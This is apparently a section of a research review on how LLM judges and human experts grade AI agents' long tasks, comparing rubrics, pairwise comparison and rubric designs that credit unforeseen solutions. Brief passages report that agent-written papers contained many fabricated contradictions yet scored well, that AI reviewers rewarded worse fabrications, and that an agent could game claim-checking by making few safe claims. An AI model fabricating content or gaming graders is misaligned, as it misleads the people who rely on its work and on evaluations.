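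Nagl describes a counter-example from US law schools, a study by Kevin Cope and colleagues of 205 student scripts from four final exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it was given the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it was given a bare prompt. Having the model compare pairs of scripts using the rubric gave no better results than ordinary rubric grading.

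This result helps interpret JudgmentBench, which changed two things at once by having lawyers either score single answers with criteria or compare answers without them. In the exam study, the model had the criteria whether it scored or compared answers, and comparing added nothing. That suggests the rubric supplied most of the useful information in that study. But the grades used as the standard came from the professor who wrote the rubric, which gives rubric grading an advantage. Similarly, the link between length and quality in JudgmentBench may have helped comparison.

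Another case in Nagl's review supports judging the whole work. A Polish examination committee failed three model-written court judgments for fundamental errors, scoring them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored the same judgments 85 to 90. A critical criterion like those in Mind2Web 2 could fail such work, but only for errors that the rubric's author had listed.

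### Rubrics compared with an unguided judge

An LLM judge that grades a single piece of work without criteria seems to do worse than one with a rubric. The clearest figures come from the German exams in Nagl's review. They measure agreement with human graders, using a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For criminal law, GPT-5's agreement rose from 0.31 with no guidance to 0.60 with the grading scheme and a sample solution, and for public law it rose from 0.58 to 0.91. But the same material lowered the agreement of the next model, GPT-5.1.

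Task-specific marking schemes can also help human markers agree. In an earlier study of the same public-law exam, which Nagl also reviews, the spread of markers' grades was 5.25 points on an 18-point scale without a scheme and 2.94 with one. Closer agreement helps a candidate whose result depends on one marker, but markers may also agree because they are all applying the same flawed scheme.

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2026) reports a similar advantage for rubrics in judging scientific writing. Coding agents received a short summary of a published paper, along with its figures, tables, references and any available code, and had to write the full paper. In preliminary tests, an unguided LLM judge was poor at distinguishing between the results, and scoring with a rubric distinguished between them better. The researchers give no figures for this comparison, so it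 explains their choice of method more than it provides evidence others can assess.

Three experienced reviewers each compared 24 pairs of generated papers. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.578 with the rubric's rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. This correlation is substantial but leaves room for many disagreements. The reviewers often preferred a concise paper when the rubric favoured a detailed one.

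Miyai and colleagues call that preference a subjective bias. The rubric could equally be at fault, because it gives points for covering the original paper's content and none for brevity. GPT-5.4 drafted the rubrics from the original papers and the researchers reviewed them, so a paper that made the same case well with less detail would lose marks.

Their results also show that an agent can score well on a rubric while making many serious factual errors. Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.86 out of 5, ahead of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 at 3.59. But the papers Claude Code wrote contained an average of 10.4 serious factual contradictions each, compared with 3.0 for Codex. The researchers counted these errors separately so that they didn't rank the agents on presentation alone. Unguided judgement doesn't solve this problem, since earlier studies they cite found that AI reviewers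 gave higher scores to papers with worse fabrications.

### Keeping the rubric whole

A judge can also use a rubric without grading each criterion separately. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared several ways of doing this. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for one score. A more elaborate method had a model divide the rubric into a weighted tree, with the weights tuned on 85 artificial examples.

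The researchers tried the tree on school students' essays and on chatbot replies to harmful requests. The table gives the average difference from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale:

| Judge | Essays, one prompt | Essays, tree | Harmful requests, one prompt | Harmful requests, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
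| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

The tree was less accurate in every comparison, though only slightly for GPT-4.1 on essays. More structure therefore does not always improve grading. The results are weaker evidence against trees like PaperBench's, because a model wrote the trees tested here and the experts' scores were judgements of the whole. For the essays, the experts had chosen one overall level from 1 to 6. For the chatbot replies, three people had each decided whether the reply performed the harmful behaviour. A judge that is asked the same overall question has an advantage in predicting such scores.

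Dev and colleagues also tried grading one item at a time on two biology benchmarks where experts had used more specific scoring guides. On the benchmark of written answers, this reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, though that rise may be due to chance. The other benchmark is closer to agents' work because it contains records of attempts to order DNA through a supplier's software. On it, GPT-4.1's error was 3.8% with a single prompt and 8.6% when it graded items separately. However, that benchmark has only six tasks, and Peng and colleagues found that newer judges graded long coding records better with one criterion per request.

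With the one-prompt method, GPT-4.1's essay scores were closer to the experts' than those of three people without writing expertise, and cost less than a thousandth as much. The report did not test comparisons between answers, which it describes as less useful when no second answer is available or when the grader needs a finer scale.

### What each method can measure

Comparison can rank pieces of work but can't show whether any of them is good enough. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding 5 to every piece's strength leaves the probability that one piece beats another unchanged, so the strengths have no fixed zero. Thirty-two failed replications of a paper could therefore produce the same strengths as thirty-two successful ones. To decide whether an agent has reached a dangerous level of ability, a developer would need the comparisons to include work of a known standard, such as a competent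 engineer's.

A bare preference also doesn't tell a developer what to improve. Chen and colleagues say the same of single overall scores. In a rubric, a failed leaf for "holidays marked" shows which step is missing from the warehouse forecast. An expert could explain each choice in writing, but that takes time, and someone would still have to sort the explanations into categories before comparing agents. Nagl notes that nobody has tested comparisons against fixed examples with a reason for each criterion.

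Rubrics provide a standard and a diagnosis only if their criteria are sound. GPT-5.4's totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3 in the legal experiment make the three sets of answers look equally good. If the excellent answers were better, these detailed scores would mislead a developer more than an admission of uncertainty would.

Based on the lawyers' median times, scoring one piece of work with a rubric takes about as long as 2.5 comparisons. Each comparison covers two pieces, so comparing is quicker only if each piece appears in fewer than about five comparisons. In the legal experiment, each answer appeared in two. Comparing every pair of the 32 attempts at a PaperBench paper would take 496 comparisons, although a design that used only some pairs would need far fewer. Reading two code repositories side by side would also take much longer than two minutes.

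### Whether comparison removes the bias or moves it

Comparison removes one cause of false fails. An expert choosing between the two warehouse forecasts can prefer the boosted trees for their 7% error, without deducting marks because they don't use ARIMA. People reading whole answers seem to treat unfamiliar approaches differently from a judge tied to a reference. On a set of German legal cases that Nagl helped to build, an LLM judge disagreed most with human graders about presentation and about results that candidates had reached by reasoning that differed from the reference solution.

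But experts have preferences too. A forecaster who has used ARIMA for twenty years may distrust boosted trees and choose the worse forecast. The lawyers in JudgmentBench leaned towards longer answers, while the reviewers in the paper-writing study often preferred shorter ones. Both groups were experts judging whole works, so profession or personal taste may have affected the ranking.

A panel reduces this problem if its members' tastes differ, because opposite preferences partly cancel out, but it strengthens the effect of a shared taste. Suppose two forecasts are equally good and each expert has a 60% chance of preferring the one made with a familiar method. A majority of 17 experts would choose that forecast about 80% of the time. The pooling that made the lawyers' ranking so accurate would turn a slight prejudice into a fairly consistent result.

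Replacing the experts with models may not help. In a Thai bar-exam study that Nagl describes, three examiners disagreed on points the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's defensible reading. The LLM judges scored answers one at a time, so the result is only weak evidence of how models would compare answers with each other.

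Nagl lists as untested whether pairwise comparison gives credit for defensible alternatives. Researchers could test this by pairing conventional and unconventional work of equal measured quality, such as two forecasts with the same error on data from a later year, and asking experts to choose without a rubric. If the experts consistently preferred the conventional work, the bias would be their own. It would be harder to correct than a rubric's bias, because an auditor can find the ARIMA criterion in a rubric and delete it, but an expert who only picks a winner gives no reasons to inspect.

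## Trials of rubric designs that credit unforeseen solutions

Deleting the ARIMA criterion would remove the warehouse rubric's bias, but also any check on how the agent chose its model. Several projects have tried to keep such checks while accepting other sound methods. Some list alternatives in advance, some word the criteria so that several methods can meet them, and others let the judge depart from the criteria.

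### Listing several ways to do the task

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) lists alternative solutions in its rubrics. The benchmark has 210 tasks, of which 100 are open-ended business questions about a database. The agent answers these by analysing the data with SQL or Python and writing a report.

Each rubric divides the user's requirements into *standards*, the analytical steps needed to meet them. Under each standard, the rubric lists one or more *paths*, each a different sound method with its own scored items. The average rubric has 5.7 standards, 12.7 paths and 22.4 items, or about two paths per standard. For each standard, the judge picks the path closest to what the agent did and applies only that path's items.

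In one task, the agent compares four sales regions over three years, measures how well each has penetrated three customer segments and how profitable it is there, and recommends where to expand. The rubric has 15 points, and the standard for penetration is worth up to 4. An agent that measures penetration by sales is graded on these items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Defines and calculates sales penetration for each year and as a three-year average | 1 |
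| Matches the reference figures, such as about 29.72% for consumers in the West | 2 |
| Draws at least three valid conclusions about market position | 1 |

An agent could also measure penetration by the number of orders. It would probably miss the 29.72% figure, but the judge would not apply the item for that figure. The judge would instead use the items on the orders path, which cover order penetration, a comparison of sales and order trends, and average order value.

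An agent can still lose marks for some choices within a path. The first item lets the agent define sales penetration, but the reference figure fits only one definition. The term could reasonably mean the West's share of all consumer sales or consumers' share of all sales in the West, and the two will usually differ. An agent whose definition doesn't match the reference could lose two points for a correct calculation.

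### Three tiers for accuracy

About two-thirds of the scoring in these rubrics concerns accuracy. Lei and colleagues accept that nobody can list every valid analysis, so they check accuracy in three ways:

- **Fixed numerical answers.** If the question has one right answer, the rubric states it. For example, the average price of the diamonds in a dataset must fall between $3,900 and $4,000.
- **Pseudo-code.** If the calculation is well defined but has several equivalent versions, the rubric sets out the steps in pseudo-code, an informal description of a program. A conversion rate, for example, can be weighted in different ways. The judge checks the inputs, the order of the steps and the treatment of missing values.
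- **General principles.** If the task is too open for either of these, the judge decides whether the method suits the purpose, whether the agent carried it out correctly, and whether the conclusions follow from the results.

The third tier is meant for methods that nobody listed. Suppose the task is to find what drives sales, and the rubric lists only regression, which estimates each factor's effect. An agent might instead fit boosted trees and use SHAP, which divides each prediction among the factors behind it. The judge could accept this under the general principles.

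Lei and colleagues write that most items belong to the first two tiers, but they do not give each tier's share. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the benchmark depends on the tier that protects unforeseen solutions.

The rules for rubric authors also include a much harsher provision, under which work that matches no valid path receives "no score for that standard", rather than losing just one item. An agent that measured penetration by the number of customers, which is not a listed path, could lose all 4 of the standard's points, or 27% of the rubric score. The rubric counts for 60% of the final grade, so the loss would be 16 points out of 100.

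Lei and colleagues present this rule as guidance for known methods and the third tier as the way to handle new ones. The two are compatible if every standard has an item based on general principles. If a standard has only numerical items, the judge has no item that applies to an unlisted method, and the judge's prompt for these tasks contains no instruction for that case.

A separate prompt, for 30 tasks in which the agent designs a database project, does cover solutions that match none of the listed paths. The judge uses its own expertise and can award up to the maximum for those paths. However, the same prompt requires a score of 0 if the judge has any hesitation, and a judge is most likely to hesitate over an unfamiliar method.

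The warehouse rubric shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose its author writes two paths for the forecast branch, one for ARIMA and one for boosted trees, and puts the accuracy check inside each path, as DAComp does. Three agents each produce a forecast with 7% error and do everything else well:

| Method | Original rubric | Two paths, no fallback | Two paths with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
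| ARIMA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boosted trees | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.50 | up to 1.00 |

Listing paths without a fallback raises the boosted trees' score but lowers the neural network's, because the network now loses credit for its accuracy as well as its method.

### Whether the lists are complete

To check for missing paths, Lei and colleagues sampled work from five language models and confirmed that the listed paths covered every method the models had used. This check is useful but small. If each model supplied one attempt at a task, a method used in a tenth of all attempts would be absent from all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Newer models may also use methods that these five never tried. Repairing rubrics after seeing more varied attempts, as *RubricCraft* does, could add some of the missing paths.

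Each path also adds work. At least three annotators wrote the rubric for each question, and authors had to run the full analysis in code to get the reference figures. A new path with numerical answers needs its own analysis.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the benchmark's standard judge, applied these rubrics much as experts did. The experts graded 300 responses from eight models, giving more than 7,000 verdicts on individual items. The judge agreed with them at a weighted kappa of 0.834, compared with 0.906 between experts. Matching the experts' ranking of the models was an easy test, since all eight judges tested did so, including the weakest, whose kappa was 0.680.

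This agreement doesn't show that the rubrics treat unlisted methods fairly, because the experts used the same rubrics. Lei and colleagues also didn't grade the same reports with a single-path rubric, so they can't tell how many false fails the extra paths prevented.

For the remaining 40% of the grade, which does not depend on paths, the judge compares the agent's report with five baseline reports on readability, depth of analysis and charts. The score is the number of baselines the report beats minus the number that beat it, divided by five, with a minimum of 0. A report that beats three, ties with one and loses to one scores 0.4. An agent that uses an unlisted method can earn these marks, but they only partly reward the quality of its analysis.

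### Milestones in mathematical proofs

Mathematics is a good place to test flexible grading because a valid proof is valid whatever method it uses. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, built a grader that starts from many known solutions to a competition problem, collected from an online forum. It works in five steps:

1. A model groups the known solutions by similarity.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof it has to grade.
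3. It divides a solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It writes a rubric that distributes 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the proof and grades it with the rubric.

Choosing the closest group is similar to choosing a path in DAComp, but the alternatives come from published solutions, so rubric authors don't have to think of them.

In one version, the model writes the rubric as *milestones*, which are intermediate statements from the known solution. A proof reaches a milestone by establishing that statement or an equivalent one. For example, the milestone "shows that the sequence is bounded" accepts any valid argument, whereas a step such as "bounds the sequence by induction" rewards one technique. However, because the milestones come from the known solution, a proof that uses a completely different approach may not reach them.

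Mahdavi and colleagues tested the grader, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of AI-written proofs that people had graded. One set came from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent competitions, and the other from problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The table gives the average difference from the human grade on a scale from 0 to 7:

| Material given to the grader | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
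|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Known solution, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Known solution and plain rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Rubric weighted by how hard each idea is to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Rubric of milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Milestones and weighting together | 1.50 | 1.36 |

Without a known solution or rubric, the grader's errors were larger than the 1.87 and 1.68 points that would have resulted on the two sets from giving every proof the average grade. Most of the improvement came from adding a rubric. Milestones reduced the error by a further 0.23 points on one set and 0.06 on the other, and weighting the steps by difficulty worked about as well. That weighting doesn't make criteria more general, so the results don't show that milestones helped by accepting more methods. Mahdavi and colleagues also report no separate results for proofs that differ from every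 known solution.

Their grader treats any contradiction with the known solution as an error. This is safe in mathematics, where two correct proofs of the same statement can't contradict each other, but it would work poorly for the warehouse, where two sound forecasts can give different figures for next March.

### Matching a different proof to the rubric

A judge can also keep the original criteria and look for equivalent steps in an unexpected proof. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a small model to write competition proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point rubric for each problem, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded the attempts.

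The grading prompt instructs the judge to match the steps of a different but valid proof to rubric checkpoints with the same logical role. One rubric gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. A periodic sequence repeats a finite set of values, so it must be bounded. A proof that establishes periodicity directly should therefore earn the 4 points for boundedness, even if it never mentions boundedness. This reasoning does not extend to the point for the inequality, which may be needed in only one method.

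The same prompt contains an instruction to "auto-penalize" a proof for omitting a rubric step, which conflicts with the instruction to accept equivalents. A shorter proof may have no step that corresponds to the inequality, and the prompt is unclear about whether such a proof should lose the point.

Qu and colleagues chose this strict prompt over a more flexible version that treats the rubric as advice and does not require the same techniques. They tested both on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 problems. They subtracted each problem's average grade from the grades of its solutions, then compared the judge's results with the human graders'. The average error was 1.21 points with the strict prompt and 1.43 with the flexible one.

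So the instruction that gave the judge more freedom made its grades less accurate overall. This doesn't show that it made grades for unusual proofs less accurate, because the average also covers failed attempts and proofs that followed the expected method. A prompt could lead the judge to misgrade a few unusual proofs and still have the lower average error. The test also used a small judge, and a stronger one might use the freedom better.

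On a second set of solutions, adding a reference proof to the strict prompt raised the error slightly, from 1.19 to 1.26. This error was measured against Gemini 3 Pro's grades, not human grades. The judge already had a detailed rubric, so the reference proof may have added little information while giving the judge another solution to match too rigidly.

### Taking the higher of two grades

In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, with two rubrics. The *fixed* rubric gives set points for particular steps. The *flexible* rubric bases the grade on whether the reasoning as a whole is sound and allows credit for uncommon methods. A model grades each answer separately with each rubric, and the student gets the higher grade.

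One question asked for the sum of this series:

2²/3⁶ + 2³/3⁷ + 2⁴/3⁸ + …

Each term is two-thirds of the one before, so the sum is (4/729) ÷ (1 − 2/3), or 4/243. One student wrote the correct expression without simplifying it, with confusing notation around it. The answer scored 3 out of 3 under the flexible rubric, matching the teaching assistant's score. It scored 2 under the fixed rubric, losing half a point for an unclear first term and half a point for the final step, and the student received the higher score of 3.

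The student had used the standard method but presented it badly, so the example shows tolerance of untidy work more than credit for an unforeseen solution.

On two quizzes in each of two courses, the higher grade was closer to the teaching assistants' grades than either rubric's grade alone. This result is hard to interpret because taking the higher grade can never lower a mark:

final grade = max(fixed grade, flexible grade)

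The result is never lower than either grade. Across the wider study, the system's marks averaged 0.40 points below the teaching assistants'. When a grader is too harsh on average, almost any rule that raises marks will bring its marks closer to the human grades, even if some of the wrong students benefit. Yu and colleagues did not test averaging the two grades, and adding the same small amount to every mark would have been a useful control.

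The rule also favours errors that raise the grade. If both grades are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher one averages about 0.56 points too high. For pass-or-fail verdicts, suppose each rubric wrongly fails 15% of sound work and wrongly passes 10% of unsound work. If the errors are independent, accepting work that passes either rubric cuts false fails to about 2% and raises false passes to 19%. The real changes would probably be smaller, because the same model applies both rubrics and is likely to repeat some of its mistakes.

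The flexible rubric gave the lower grade in some cases where individual steps were correct but did not fit together. The rule discards that lower grade, even though looking at the whole answer is most useful in these cases. It would be safer to have a person review large disagreements between the two rubrics.

Independent reviewers checked 3,851 of the system's evaluations and judged 10.7% incorrect. They found that, apart from misreading handwriting, the system repeatedly deducted too many marks for valid methods that the rubric did not list, and gave too many marks to answers that followed the rubric's familiar steps with faulty reasoning. Yu and colleagues do not report how often each of these two errors occurred.

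### Checking the answer's own claims

*JADE* (2026) uses a fixed set of evaluation skills for every answer but takes the claims it checks from the answer itself. A judge working this way could check the boosted-tree report's claim of 7% error and its finding that demand jumps when a competitor runs out of stock, which the original rubric did not cover.

This kind of check can't find what a report leaves out. If the agent never states a range of likely demand, the judge has no claim to test, and only the fixed part of the evaluation can catch the omission. An agent might also score well by making only a few safe claims, so the fixed part has to assess whether the report covers enough.

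### Recording which criteria depend on which

Starace and colleagues suggested dependency graphs for future rubrics but did not test them. Such a graph would record, for example, that "order chosen by an information criterion" applies only if the agent fitted an ARIMA model.

Whether this helps an unforeseen solution depends on how the scoring software uses the graph. For the boosted-tree forecast with 7% error, there are at least three possibilities:

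| Use of the graph | Score |
|---|---|
| None, as in the original rubric | 0.75 |
| Skip the leaf about the model's order, because it does not apply | 0.83 |
| Fail every leaf that depends on the ARIMA leaf, including the one for accuracy | 0.50 |

Skipping the inapplicable leaf removes one of the two penalties for not using ARIMA, but the agent still fails the ARIMA leaf, whose share of the branch grows from a quarter to a third. The last option would be worse than having no graph, and it would also be mistaken, since a forecast can be accurate without ARIMA.

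Lei and colleagues tested strict dependency scoring on tasks where agents build a chain of database tables. Software, rather than a model, compares each table with a reference. They calculated one score by testing each table with correct inputs, and another by giving a table 0 if any earlier table it depends on is wrong. When GPT-5 built the whole chain from scratch, it scored 62.0% on the first measure and 30.8% on the second. The second score fairly measures whether the finished chain works, but if the reference for an early table were too narrow, one false fail there would cause many more. The sequential checks in *Mind2Web 2* carry a similar risk.

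### The cost of general criteria

All these designs, like the reworded warehouse criterion, give the judge more to decide, and the verdict depends more on the judge as the criterion becomes more general. For example, assessing an analysis that uses boosted trees and SHAP takes far more expertise than checking a figure against 29.72%.

The experts in DAComp also agreed less when the question was more open. Their weighted kappa was 0.906 on rubric items, but between 0.60 and 0.75 when they compared reports for readability, depth and charts. The two tasks differ in other ways, so openness may not explain the whole gap.

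A general criterion is worth using if it prevents more mistakes than it causes. Suppose a specific criterion excludes a share u of sound work because of its method, and the judge wrongly fails a share e of the rest. If the judge wrongly fails a share g of sound work under a general criterion, the general one causes fewer false fails when:

g < u + (1 − u)e

If e is 5% and 10% of sound submissions use an excluded method, the general criterion is better as long as the judge's false-fail rate with that criterion stays below 14.5%. If only 1% do, the limit is about 6%. This favours specific criteria for PaperBench, where agents are supposed to follow the paper, and general ones for the warehouse forecast.

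A judge with more freedom may also accept unsound work, so false passes need a separate comparison. A mathematician who reviewed some of QED-Nano's proofs agreed with the automatic grader on most problems. The one large discrepancy was over a long, calculation-heavy solution to an IMO problem, which the mathematician judged incorrect because of an algebraic error and several gaps. Other models often tried similar approaches to that problem, but checking this one took more care than recognising a familiar argument.

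### What kinds of work the trials covered

Most of the trials used work much shorter than a PaperBench replication:

| Design | Work in the trial | Comparison with another grading design |
|---|---|---|
| Several paths, Lei and colleagues | Data analysis by agents, ending in a report | None |
| Fallback for unlisted paths, Lei and colleagues | Database designs by agents | None |
| Milestones, Mahdavi and colleagues | Competition proofs | Slightly closer to human grades than a plain rubric |
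| Equivalent checkpoints under a strict prompt, Qu and colleagues | Competition proofs | Closer to human grades than a more flexible prompt |
| Higher of two grades, Yu and colleagues | Handwritten calculus answers | Closer to human grades than either rubric alone |
| Dependency graph for PaperBench's criteria | None | None |

The data-analysis tasks are the closest to long-horizon work, because agents write hundreds of lines of code, interpret intermediate results and produce a report. But their rubrics average 22 items, compared with 416 leaves in PaperBench. Extending listed paths to a rubric as large as PaperBench's would take a lot of work. Grading would also be harder, because the judge would have to identify the agent's method at hundreds of points in a repository before choosing the right criteria.

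The trials that compared rubric designs used proofs and calculus answers, and they measured agreement across all solutions combined. None reported a separate false-fail rate for sound solutions that the rubric's author had not foreseen.
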